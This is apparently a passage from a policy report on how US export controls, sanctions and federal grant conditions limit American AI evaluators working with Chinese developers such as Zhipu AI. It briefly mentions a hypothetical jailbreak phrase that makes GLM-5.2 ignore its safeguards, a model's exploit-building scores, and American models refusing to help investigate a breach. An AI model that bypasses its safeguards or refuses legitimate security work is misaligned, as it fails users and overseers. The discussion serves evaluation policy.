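Research institutions often go further than export rules require. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has a "general practice of declining" activities with listed organisations, according to its *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*. The guidance covers visits, joint research, gifts and guest lectures. A researcher who wants an exception needs an export review and then approval from divisional leadership. Even if the reviewers find no legal obstacle, the leadership weighs political risk, reputational risk and the risk of not engaging. A researcher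 there who wanted to give a talk at Zhipu AI about published benchmarks could therefore be refused permission even if export rules allowed the talk.

George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, warns its researchers that working with a listed partner carries a high risk of transferring something by accident. This is a reasonable worry for evaluators, because a colleague who shares a screen to show a chart may have unpublished test code open in another window. If Zhipu AI is on the call, this could be an export without a licence. An institution that bans all contact avoids this risk but also loses conversations that would have been legal and useful.

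### Testing the public GLM models

An American evaluator who downloads GLM weights and runs them on a private machine sends nothing to Zhipu AI, so the listing does not require a licence. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 while the company was listed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Hugging Face, the American company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards.

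Using Zhipu AI's own online service needs more thought because every prompt goes to a listed company. Most test questions are not "technology" under the EAR, so sending them causes no difficulty. But a coding test may ask the model to find a bug in a folder of unpublished source code, and uploading that folder to Zhipu AI's servers would probably count as exporting software to the company. The evaluator can avoid this by running the public weights elsewhere.

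The same point applies to a programme Zhipu AI announced in August 2026, which lets maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan it for flaws. An American maintainer can generally submit code that is already public, but submitting a private copy would be risky.

**Reporting a flaw** to the company is less straightforward. An evaluator might discover a phrase that makes GLM-5.2 ignore its safeguards. Telling Zhipu AI that the model answered 40 of 50 dangerous requests when given the phrase only reports a test result. A private memo that explains why the safeguard fails and how to change the software to fix it is closer to "technology". If the memo is technology, the evaluator needs a licence to send it, even if its purpose is helpful.

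The exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities don't remove the licence requirement. They lift a specific control on technology for intrusion software, but the information is still subject to the EAR, so sharing it with a listed company like Zhipu AI requires a licence. BIS dealt with this problem after it listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, when it issued a temporary general licence that allowed, among other things, some disclosure of security flaws to the company. Zhipu AI's entry contains no similar allowance.

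The evaluator could publish the memo, which would generally take it outside the EAR but would also show attackers how to use the flaw. It could instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion and wait. A private warning is less useful than usual for an open-weight model, because the developer can fix the next version but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

An evaluator who wanted to send the company **an unpublished test set** would have to sort its contents as in the constructed example, but the result would be stricter. The questions alone, if they contain no technology, could arguably be sent without a licence, but test code and any answer key with unpublished technical know-how would need one, even if both were EAR99. The law probably prevents little in practice, since few evaluators would want a developer to have their private questions.

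### GLM-5.3 and testing before release

Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and held back the weights for about two weeks. The model was much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the company's own tests, its score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build working attacks, was 54.4 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments and help check its safety. Other customers could already use it through the company's paid services.

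There is no public evidence that an American organisation was among the partners. Neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* names any of them, and SemiAnalysis mentions only that Zhipu AI worked with security teams in China. There could still have been an American partner, because a company testing with a listed developer would have good reason not to disclose it.

Zhipu AI's listing would not have stopped an American organisation from accepting access to the model on the company's machines, sending ordinary prompts and reading the replies. The organisation could also have shared its scores with the company. But it might have needed a licence to share detailed advice on repairing a weakness, or any unpublished test code.

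If Zhipu AI had instead sent the unreleased weights to California, they would have become subject to the EAR on arrival. Sending back an altered copy would then have been an export to a listed company. On a literal reading, returning the original files would have been one too. The American side could also have lost the exclusion for fundamental research by signing a confidentiality agreement.

An American partner could therefore have examined the model but could have given its developer only limited help in return. BIS would have been unlikely to issue a licence within two weeks, even if it had been willing to grant one.

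The alternative was to wait for the weights, test them independently and publish the results, which is legal but too late to affect the release. Before release, an evaluator's warning can lead the developer to strengthen safeguards, delay or keep the weights private. Once the weights are out, as Zhipu AI acknowledged, the developer can't control how people modify or use the model. The listing therefore hinders joint testing of open-weight models at the stage when it could do the most good.

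### Work on shared standards

Section 734.10 of the EAR, the exclusion for standards-related work, is one way to cooperate with a listed company on unpublished material. After Huawei was listed in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still discuss technical details in standards bodies where Huawei was a member, and some held back. BIS responded in 2020 with a rule allowing this work with Huawei, extended it to other listed organisations in 2022 and broadened it again in 2024.

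The exclusion for standards work covers EAR99 material and some lightly controlled items. Releases under it fall outside the EAR, so the Entity List doesn't restrict them. An American group and Zhipu AI could probably exchange unpublished drafts and sample code under the exclusion to write a public guideline on, for example, how to test whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive further training.

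An ordinary joint evaluation would be much harder to fit under the exclusion. Joint use by two organisations does not make a secret question set standards work. Using a published testing standard on GLM-5.3 might count as "applying" it, but an evaluator would be wise to ask BIS before relying on that argument. The exclusion also does not cover most controlled technology.

The Huawei case shows that clearer rules can reduce caution. BIS could issue similar guidance on safety testing without removing anyone from the list. For example, it could say when a private report to a listed AI developer counts as technology.

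### The suspended rule on affiliates

A listing normally covers only the organisations it names, including their branches. A separate subsidiary is not covered unless it acts as a front or agent for its parent. If Zhipu AI set up a separate company in Singapore, an American could generally send that company EAR99 code after making sure that the code would not end up with a listed part of the group.

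BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any organisation in which listed entities together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of an unlisted company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another, which the rule would cover. Control through board seats is not enough to trigger the rule, and it does not apply to companies in the United States.

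The rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Shortly before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will then return automatically unless BIS acts again. *National Law Review* gives 10 January itself as the day the rule takes effect, so a careful evaluator would be ready by then.

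The future of the Affiliates Rule seems to depend on trade talks. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that Washington agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension now ends when the extended trade truce does. An American planning a joint test for the spring of 2027 can't yet know whether a partner's owners will matter, so it makes sense to ask the partner about them now.

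### Listed evaluators

The Entity List also includes a Chinese evaluator, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added on 25 March 2025. The academy is one of the eight founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to the BIS rule *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), it had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. As with Zhipu AI, supplying the academy with any item subject to the EAR requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. The academy's entry is slightly stricter because it also covers certain items made abroad with American technology.

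The academy objected strongly to its listing. It described itself as a private, non-profit research institution (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also said that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). These statements don't answer the allegation about defence work, since an institute can do both safety and military research. But the listing did restrict an organisation that Americans might have approached for a joint test.

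The listing also complicates work with CnAISDA as a whole. It does not automatically extend to the association or its seven other founders. But if an American team sends unpublished test code to the association for all its members to use, the academy becomes one of the end users and the team needs a licence. To avoid needing one, the team would have to send the code only to particular unlisted members and get a believable assurance that they would not pass it on. The Affiliates Rule would probably change little, because it depends on ownership and an association has members instead of owners.

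The 2025 rules that listed Zhipu AI and the academy do not name Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Peking University or any other founder of the association. This is only partly reassuring, because BIS has listed Chinese research bodies in many other rules. George Mason University warns its staff about the University of Science and Technology of China and several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which BIS had listed by May 2024. It does not name the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which helped to found the association. An American evaluator should search the US government's Consolidated Screening List for the exact institute, since the parent body's name gives little indication of whether that institute is listed.

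An address can also wrongly suggest a link to a listed organisation. BIS treats a shared address as a red flag, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu AI have offices in neighbouring buildings at 1 Zhongguancun East Road. Another organisation there may have to show that it is separate before an American can safely send it anything.

### Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, on a different list, naming it a Chinese military company (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). That list mainly affects Pentagon contracts and does not by itself require export licences. On 23 November, BIS moved to put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). The same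 filing named Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a dispute over AI chips. Alibaba called Apex's listing an error and said it had never diverted restricted chips.

A subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent, and the Affiliates Rule would not change that, because it covers companies owned by listed entities, not the owners of those entities. The Apex listing therefore doesn't require an American to get a licence before sending EAR99 test code to Alibaba's Qwen team in China, as long as none of it goes to Apex. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, is not named in the two 2025 rules or in the report on the November filing.

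DeepSeek has come much closer to a listing. The government committee approved it for the Entity List in 2025, along with more than 100 other companies, but BIS did not publish the decision, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in June. Its two unnamed sources said the administration was trying to avoid further tension with Beijing. BIS had published no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The report does not name most of the other approved companies, so they could include other Chinese AI developers.

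An unpublished decision imposes no licence requirement, and the November filing, as reported, does not name DeepSeek, so Americans can still treat the company as absent from the Entity List. But other export rules may apply. In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. An evaluator planning to help the company directly would have to take that claim seriously, because the separate rule on services to military-intelligence users applies whether or not they are listed.

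BIS could also list DeepSeek without first giving notice or inviting comments, and its 2025 listings gave a short grace period only to certain shipments already in transit. An American team halfway through a joint test with DeepSeek could keep using the public weights but would have to stop, on the day of the listing, sending the company unpublished code.

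## The NeurIPS ban on sanctioned institutions, March 2026

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a Chinese organisation, and financial sanctions also restrict what they do for it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the strictest list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List. Americans may not pay anyone on it, take their money, or supply them with goods or services, even free ones, unless OFAC gives permission or an exemption applies.

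In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, applied this ban to many more Chinese institutions than the law covers. They corrected the mistake within four days. The dispute matters to evaluators because NeurIPS has a track for papers on evaluations and datasets, and because running a test for a Chinese partner could also count as a "service".

### The week of 23 March

The California non-profit behind NeurIPS published its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. In it, NeurIPS said it would not accept papers from sanctioned institutions, claiming that US law prohibited "services" to people representing them and that these services included peer review, editing and publishing. The clause linked to OFAC's Sanctions List Search, which covers several lists. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis by an independent blog, reproduces the original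 clause.

On Wednesday the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The Chinese Association of Automation called for its own boycott the next day. Some researchers outside China joined in. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, who refused to review any papers.

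NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a matter of "legal requirements" and said it was taking legal advice, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026).

On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It also said that papers accepted at the 2026 conference would no longer count as representative work in its evaluations. NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards and limited the rule to institutions on the SDN List. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described this as the conference's policy in earlier years.

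In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The apology was still on its home page months later. The Chinese societies' boycott probably sped up the correction. But the rule was legally mistaken with or without the boycott, so its reversal doesn't show that a boycott can get an American organisation to ignore sanctions.

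### Which list an institution is on

OFAC's search tool includes the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Americans may not trade the public shares or other securities of companies on that list but may still provide services to them. A search for "Huawei" returns a match, and users have to read the entry's label to learn that it concerns securities. NeurIPS linked to the tool as if any match meant that an institution was banned.

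The Entity List isn't in OFAC's tool, because the Commerce Department keeps it. The Pentagon has its own list too.

| List | Kept by | Main restriction | May an American run a test for a listed organisation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDN List | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services | No, without OFAC's permission |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Trading in the company's securities | Yes |
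| Entity List | Commerce | Sending items subject to the EAR | Generally yes, if no such item goes to it |
| Chinese military companies list | Defense | Mainly Pentagon contracts | Generally yes |

Press accounts confused these lists. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the excluded companies, which was a fair reading of the handbook but not of the law. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) listed Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision as SDNs. Global Times quoted the corrected clause, which mentions only SDNs, as if it were the original.

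Those five companies and the facial-recognition company CloudWalk are on the Entity List and the military-industrial list, although the two lists sometimes name different companies in the same corporate group. They are not on the SDN List. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list. Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are on the Entity List, which does not stop an American from reviewing their papers.

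The SDN List includes about 873 Chinese organisations, according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Many have nothing to do with research, since the Treasury often uses the list against drug traffickers and militants. But the list matters to an evaluator looking for a partner in cyber testing, because in January 2025 the Treasury added Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company that it linked to state-backed hacking.

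OFAC also applies the restrictions to any company in which SDNs together own 50 per cent or more, even if that company is not itself listed, so a name search can miss restricted companies. This ownership rule is in force, unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule for the Entity List.

The corrected clause is still loosely worded. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* excludes anyone the organisers reasonably believe to be "affiliated with" an SDN, which could cover a minority investor or a shared laboratory that the ownership rule would not. It also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, a harmless error that suggests nobody checked the new text very carefully.

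### What the exemption for information protects

The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994, bars the president from using the main sanctions statute to ban the import or export of "information or informational materials", including publications, films and CD-ROMs, in any format. The statute also protects personal communication that transfers nothing of value (Morgan Lewis, *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers*, 2024).

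OFAC reads the exemption as covering finished work. Sanctions regulations reproduced by FindLaw (2025) exclude material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. The definition in TURBOFAC's *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* also excludes export-controlled material and software that is not publicly available. An American can therefore send an SDN a published paper about a test, but can't rely on the exemption to send unpublished test code.

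Peer review falls between finished work and new work, because reviewers comment on a paper that may then change. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body that publishes many technical journals, had restricted its editing of papers from sanctioned countries. According to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*, most other American publishers had not, and Howard Berman, the congressman who wrote the amendment, called OFAC's position "patently absurd".

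In April 2004 OFAC (2004) told IEEE that it could review and copy-edit such papers without a licence. Reviewers could point out flaws, ask for more data and suggest a different analysis, as long as the authors chose and made the changes themselves. But if an American scholar worked closely enough with an author in a sanctioned country to become a co-author, OFAC would consider that a prohibited service.

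OFAC applied its conclusion to authors in sanctioned countries and to any author "with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", which seems to include SDNs. If so, NeurIPS still overstates the law when it says reviewing an SDN's paper is strictly prohibited. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* calls the question unsettled because no court has ruled on it, and treats a 2024 settlement about conference speakers as the closest precedent. The 2004 letter seems closer because it deals with peer review itself.

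The letter is a limited defence for a conference, though. OFAC wrote it about one publisher's procedures and issued further guidance on publishing in 2016. A conference also sells registrations, gives prizes and sometimes pays for travel, and the exemption doesn't clearly cover any of these.

Co-authorship with an SDN carries more risk. Later in 2004 OFAC issued general permissions for Americans to write with people in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, but those permissions were part of those countries' sanctions programmes and do not cover every SDN. The United States has no comparable programme for China as a whole, so sanctions law does not restrict a joint paper with Tsinghua University or Shanghai AI Laboratory unless one of the SDN restrictions applies to the partner.

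### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

IEEE faced a similar problem when the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. IEEE told journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers, and a screenshot of the instruction spread on Chinese social media, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. IEEE reasoned that because parts of peer review are not public, an editor who sent a Huawei engineer an unpublished manuscript might be exporting technology to a listed company.

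This worry was more reasonable than the one behind the NeurIPS ban, because the Entity List did apply to Huawei and manuscripts do contain technical information. The mistake was about the exclusion for material that authors intend to publish.

IEEE asked the US government for clarification and lifted the limits on 2 June, less than two weeks after its first statement. José Moura (2019) wrote in *A message from the IEEE President* that IEEE had acted quickly to protect members and volunteers from "significant penalties". Under the revised guidance (IEEE, 2019), Huawei employees could submit and review papers, edit journals and speak at open conferences. IEEE gave no such assurance about private technical conversations, and told members to ask their own lawyers.

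A Huawei engineer can review a paper about a new safety test, but the Entity List restricts sending the engineer the test's private code.

The Commerce Department's answer to IEEE concerned export rules, so it doesn't settle what OFAC counts as a service. NeurIPS corrected its own rule without announcing any new OFAC ruling. Yasser Roudi, a researcher at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

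### Would running a test be a service?

Running a test for someone is a service in the ordinary sense, and OFAC would very probably treat it as one. This matters only if the client or partner is an SDN or is treated as one because of its owners. If Zhipu AI asked an American non-profit to run a public benchmark on GLM-5.3 and report the scores, sanctions law would not forbid it. The export rules would generally allow it too, as long as the non-profit sent the company nothing subject to the EAR and the work was not for a military-intelligence user.

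A dispute over conference speakers is the best guide to OFAC's view. In April 2022 the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American non-profit, asked OFAC for permission to let sanctioned people speak at an event in Beirut. OFAC refused because it considered giving them an audience to be a service. The foundation sued, and in November 2024 OFAC reversed its decision and said no licence was necessary.

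According to Morgan Lewis, OFAC relied on four facts: the foundation would have no financial dealings with the speakers, would give them nothing of value such as lodging, would not act on their behalf, and would not arrange any specialised training or assistance. Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation* calls the decision narrow and warns that it may not apply to other cases. But OFAC repeated the basic point about speakers in a 2025 letter, according to TURBOFAC, a sanctions law database.

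A test commissioned by an SDN would fail at least two of these conditions, even if the American evaluator worked for free. The evaluator would be acting on the SDN's behalf, and a report on where the SDN's model fails is specialised assistance. Downloading the weights from a public website would not change this, because the prohibition applies to the work done for the SDN.

Independent testing is easier to defend because an evaluator who chooses to test an SDN's public model, pays the developer nothing and publishes the results for everyone isn't performing a service for the developer. It is less clear whether model weights count as informational materials. A separate Justice Department rule on data transfers, reproduced in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, limits the term to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. That definition doesn't govern OFAC's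 sanctions, but it is a reason to get advice before downloading an SDN's weights or accepting its licence terms.

Anyone running a joint evaluation with several Chinese partners needs to check each one, because going through one partner doesn't avoid the restriction on another. The same is true of the Entity List.

### The case for caution, and its cost

Lawyers often advise clients to be more cautious than the rule requires. Morgan Lewis, for example, warns Americans not to give technical information to sanctioned people or receive it from them. Taken literally, this warning would rule out discussing a published benchmark with a Specially Designated National (SDN), although the statute protects much ordinary communication.

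Such advice is well founded because OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so an American can break the rules without knowing that the other party was an SDN. In 2025 the maximum was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations can lead to prison. OFAC considers the circumstances and closes some cases with a warning, but even then a small non-profit could already have spent more on lawyers than on the test.

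Asking the government first can also take too long. IEEE got an answer in days, but the organisers of the Beirut event waited about two and a half years and had to sue. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025 and relies on volunteers, who can't be expected to work out who owns every author's employer. A simple rule like refusing SDNs is sensible in that position.

Those arguments support careful screening against the SDN List but not the March handbook, because adding companies that face only a ban on securities trading didn't reduce the legal risk of providing services.

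Excess caution is common at American universities too. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at a public university told The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Mengye Ren of New York University, who was a communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, said that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Sanctions law doesn't forbid a talk at an ordinary Chinese university, though researchers may also be thinking of visas or past federal investigations into scientists of Chinese heritage.

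The NeurIPS mistake also made Chinese researchers more cautious. In April, weeks after the apology, CAST was still refusing to count the conference's 2026 papers. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" at home and damage their careers.

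## The National Science Foundation's limits on work with listed entities

US law does not ban services to every Chinese institution on a US list, although NeurIPS thought it did. But a research funder can impose a similar ban as a condition of its grants. On 8 July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities, announced a condition that would stop its money from supporting research with listed organisations, even research that is fully public and needs no export licence.

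### The July 2026 letter

NSF announced the policy in a "Dear Colleague Letter", a notice to researchers and universities, numbered NSF 26-022. USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026) summarises its three bans:

- NSF money may not support research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees.
- Senior and key personnel on an NSF project may not collaborate with a listed organisation or its employees on the research that NSF funds.
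- The same people may not hold a position at a listed organisation, or receive research support from one.

The last of these bans applies for the duration of the NSF award. "Senior/key personnel" usually means everyone the approved proposal identifies in that role or includes a CV for, according to the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. When submitting a proposal, these people and a university official must certify that they comply. NSF intends the policy to cover its contracts and other research agreements as well as grants.

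Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists in the letter's appendix. The lists come from the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, among others, and include the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which names Alibaba. The Pentagon's list doesn't stop an American from writing a paper with an Alibaba researcher, but NSF's condition would prohibit using an NSF grant to pay for that work.

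The letter does not define "collaboration". Steptoe warns that joint papers, visiting scholars, data sharing and projects with several institutions could all count. Neither Steptoe nor USC describes any exception for open research or safety work.

The letter doesn't specify penalties either, but federal agencies can end an award, reject a proposal or exclude an organisation from future funding. A false certification could also violate the False Claims Act, which penalises organisations that knowingly mislead the government to get money. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes recklessly, so a university that signs without checking its researchers' partners risks liability.

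NSF plans to start applying the restrictions in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, when its new grant guidance or related purchasing policy takes effect. The policy was still pending in early November. Granted's *NSF Grants*, a blog for grant applicants, reports that NSF sent the revised guidance to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 28 October, with a final comment period running to about 27 November. Applicants may encounter the restrictions sooner, though. *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026) told researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln that NSF had already begun using them in some reviews of proposals and awards.

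### Why the condition reaches further than export law

Export rules restrict transfers of items and information, so they must define which transfers they cover, and they exclude published material and fundamental research. NSF's condition doesn't need such an exclusion because it only denies funding for the research and doesn't make it illegal. NSF can deny that funding based entirely on who the partner is.

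*NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects to this use of the lists. It argues that the lists do not themselves ban scientific cooperation and that export rules exempt open research. This is broadly right about the Entity List, but it doesn't show that NSF has misread the law. Guidance from the University of California, San Francisco explains that the lists have different legal effects and that funders may use them to add their own restrictions.

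A researcher who breaks only the grant condition has not made an illegal export, but the cost to the university could still be large. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* says that NSF gave the university $37.3 million in fiscal 2026. A university with that much NSF funding is unlikely to risk it over one benchmark paper that might count as a "collaboration."

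### A public benchmark with the Beijing Academy

Suppose a professor at an American university has an NSF grant to study how to test AI models. She and a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence want to write a 1,000-question benchmark that measures how reliably open-weight models refuse dangerous requests. They plan to publish all the questions, code and scores. The grant pays the salary of her postdoctoral researcher, who will write half the questions.

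The academy is on the Entity List, but the team can write the paper without an export licence as long as it shares only material it intends to publish.

Under NSF's condition, the same paper would probably put the grant at risk. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a university in New York State, tells its researchers to assume that collaboration includes writing papers with a listed organisation's staff if the papers arise from NSF-funded research. RPI's *General Research Security Requirements* also counts sharing NSF-funded data, software or unpublished results as part of a joint project. This is one university's reading, but Research & Development World reports that NASA, another funder, similarly told some grant holders that co-authorship might violate the Wolf Amendment, which bars them from using NASA money for bilateral work with China.

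Removing the Chinese researcher's name from the paper wouldn't solve the problem, because the two sides would still have done the research together and would have misled readers about who did it.

The condition also applies if the academy pays its own researcher, because it concerns the NSF money on the American side. If the academy gave the professor free computing time, that would arguably be research support, which she may not accept during the award, even for an unrelated project. An unpaid honorary post at the academy could also violate the ban on appointments.

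The limits depend on where the Chinese co-author works now, so they may apply even if the professor has known that person for years, as with a former student who took a job in Beijing. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns staff about work with former Rochester researchers for this reason.

The ban on collaboration covers only research that the professor's NSF award funds, so in principle she could write the benchmark with the academy using private money. She could not use the postdoc's paid hours, the grant's computers or any unpublished code from the NSF project. Keeping the work separate is hard in a small group where everyone works on every project, and thanking NSF in the acknowledgements out of habit would suggest that the grant had paid for the paper. A colleague with no federal funding could do the same work much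 more easily.

If the professor already has her grant, the new rule might not apply to it. Steptoe says it is unclear whether NSF will apply the policy to existing awards. For an earlier research-security rule that took effect in December 2025, NSF's *Policies and Procedures* exempted awards made before that date and limited each certification to the project in the proposal. NSF could do the same here, but the professor would be wise to get an answer in writing before she starts.

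She could still test the academy's public models, or Zhipu AI's, without a Chinese partner. Downloading weights and running them on a university computer is not collaboration in any ordinary sense. Paying a listed developer for its online service is less clearly allowed, because Steptoe thinks the policy's mention of contracts could extend it to buying standard research tools or services.

### The Defense Department's stricter conditions

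NSF said it wanted to align its approach with the Defense Department's, according to AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The department also funds a great deal of university research, and its restrictions already apply. Washburn writes that the department's 2026 decision matrix for fundamental research bars the use of its money for research with organisations on 13 lists. Nebraska's researchers must end such collaborations on department-funded projects immediately.

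Congress has written some of these limits into law. A summary from the Association of American Universities (AAU) describes a ban on Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on the "Section 1286 list", the Pentagon's list of foreign research institutions it considers a security risk. AAU adds that the defence law for fiscal 2026 continued an earlier restriction on funding people who receive support from those institutions. The Pentagon can't drop these limits by itself, whereas NSF could withdraw a condition that rests only on its own policy.

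The Pentagon's conditions also cover equipment from listed organisations, so they can affect evaluators who have no Chinese partner. A Pentagon-funded team could not run its tests on a Huawei server. A downloaded model isn't equipment in the usual sense, but a cautious university might treat it as a listed supplier's product. Nebraska already advises researchers with other federal grants to look for alternatives to software from listed organisations, but an evaluator testing Alibaba's Qwen for flaws can't substitute another model.

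American models can raise a similar problem. Washburn says the Pentagon has prohibited the use of Anthropic's AI platforms, such as Claude, in connection with Pentagon funding. A Pentagon-funded comparison of Chinese and American models would therefore have to leave out one of the main American developers.

### Proposals to cover all federal research money

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, wants other agencies to follow the Pentagon and NSF. In May 2026 he introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which would ban the use of any federal research award to collaborate with a listed organisation or anyone associated with it. A draft from that month counts co-authorship and sharing data or software as collaboration, but allows waivers. The Senate has its own version. In July, Moolenaar was still calling on Congress to pass the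 bill.

Moolenaar's earlier proposal, the SAFE Research Act of 2025, went further. It would have denied federal research money to scientists because of collaborations during the previous five years, so a researcher could have lost funding over work that broke no rule at the time. The House included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but it was not in the final law.

A rule that OMB proposed in May 2026 would cover even more Chinese partners. The draft, which Granted quotes, would prohibit federal financial assistance for collaboration with a "covered foreign country", a term that includes China, or with any entity that such a country owns or controls. The rule could therefore stop a federally funded team from working with Tsinghua University, a state university, even if Tsinghua were not a listed entity. Congress has paused the wider set of OMB changes until 11 December 2026,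 according to *Guidance on National Science Foundation's Proposed Changes*, a paper from the teachers' union AFT.

| Measure | Status | Money covered | Partners ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF 26-022 | Announced for fiscal 2027 | NSF awards | Organisations on 12 lists and their employees |
| Defense Department matrix | In force | Pentagon-funded fundamental research | Organisations on 13 lists |
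| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Bill introduced in May 2026 | All federal research awards | Listed organisations and people associated with them |
| SAFE Research Act | Left out of the fiscal 2026 defence law | Federal research money | People tied to "hostile" foreign entities, including past partners |
| OMB rule | Proposed, paused until 11 December 2026 | All federal financial assistance | China and entities it owns or controls |

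None of the measures in the table would stop an evaluator without a federal award from working with the academy. But the OMB rule would affect groups without an NSF grant if they take money from another agency, as Carnegie Mellon did from NIST for its AI testing centre.

### Public money and military ties

Supporters of these conditions point out that the public pays for the research. Moolenaar called it "straightforward" to stop federal money from funding work with Chinese organisations that threaten national security or abuse human rights. People who build a test together also learn skills from each other that never appear in the paper, so publishing the results does not fully address his concern.

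A professor would also struggle to find out whether a Chinese partner does military work. She can't check from her office, for example, whether BIS is right about the Beijing Academy's defence work. A government list at least leaves that judgment to people with access to intelligence. And if NSF and the Pentagon share an approach, universities don't have to follow two sets of rules.

The policy's weakness is that it ignores what the partners are working on. The academy could download the finished benchmark once it came out, so it would gain fairly little from helping to write it. The American side might gain good questions in Chinese and a better idea of how a Chinese institute tests its models. Officials judging the project by itself could weigh those benefits against the risk. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which summarises a report in *Science*,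 says that NSF has abandoned its earlier attempt to do this and that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

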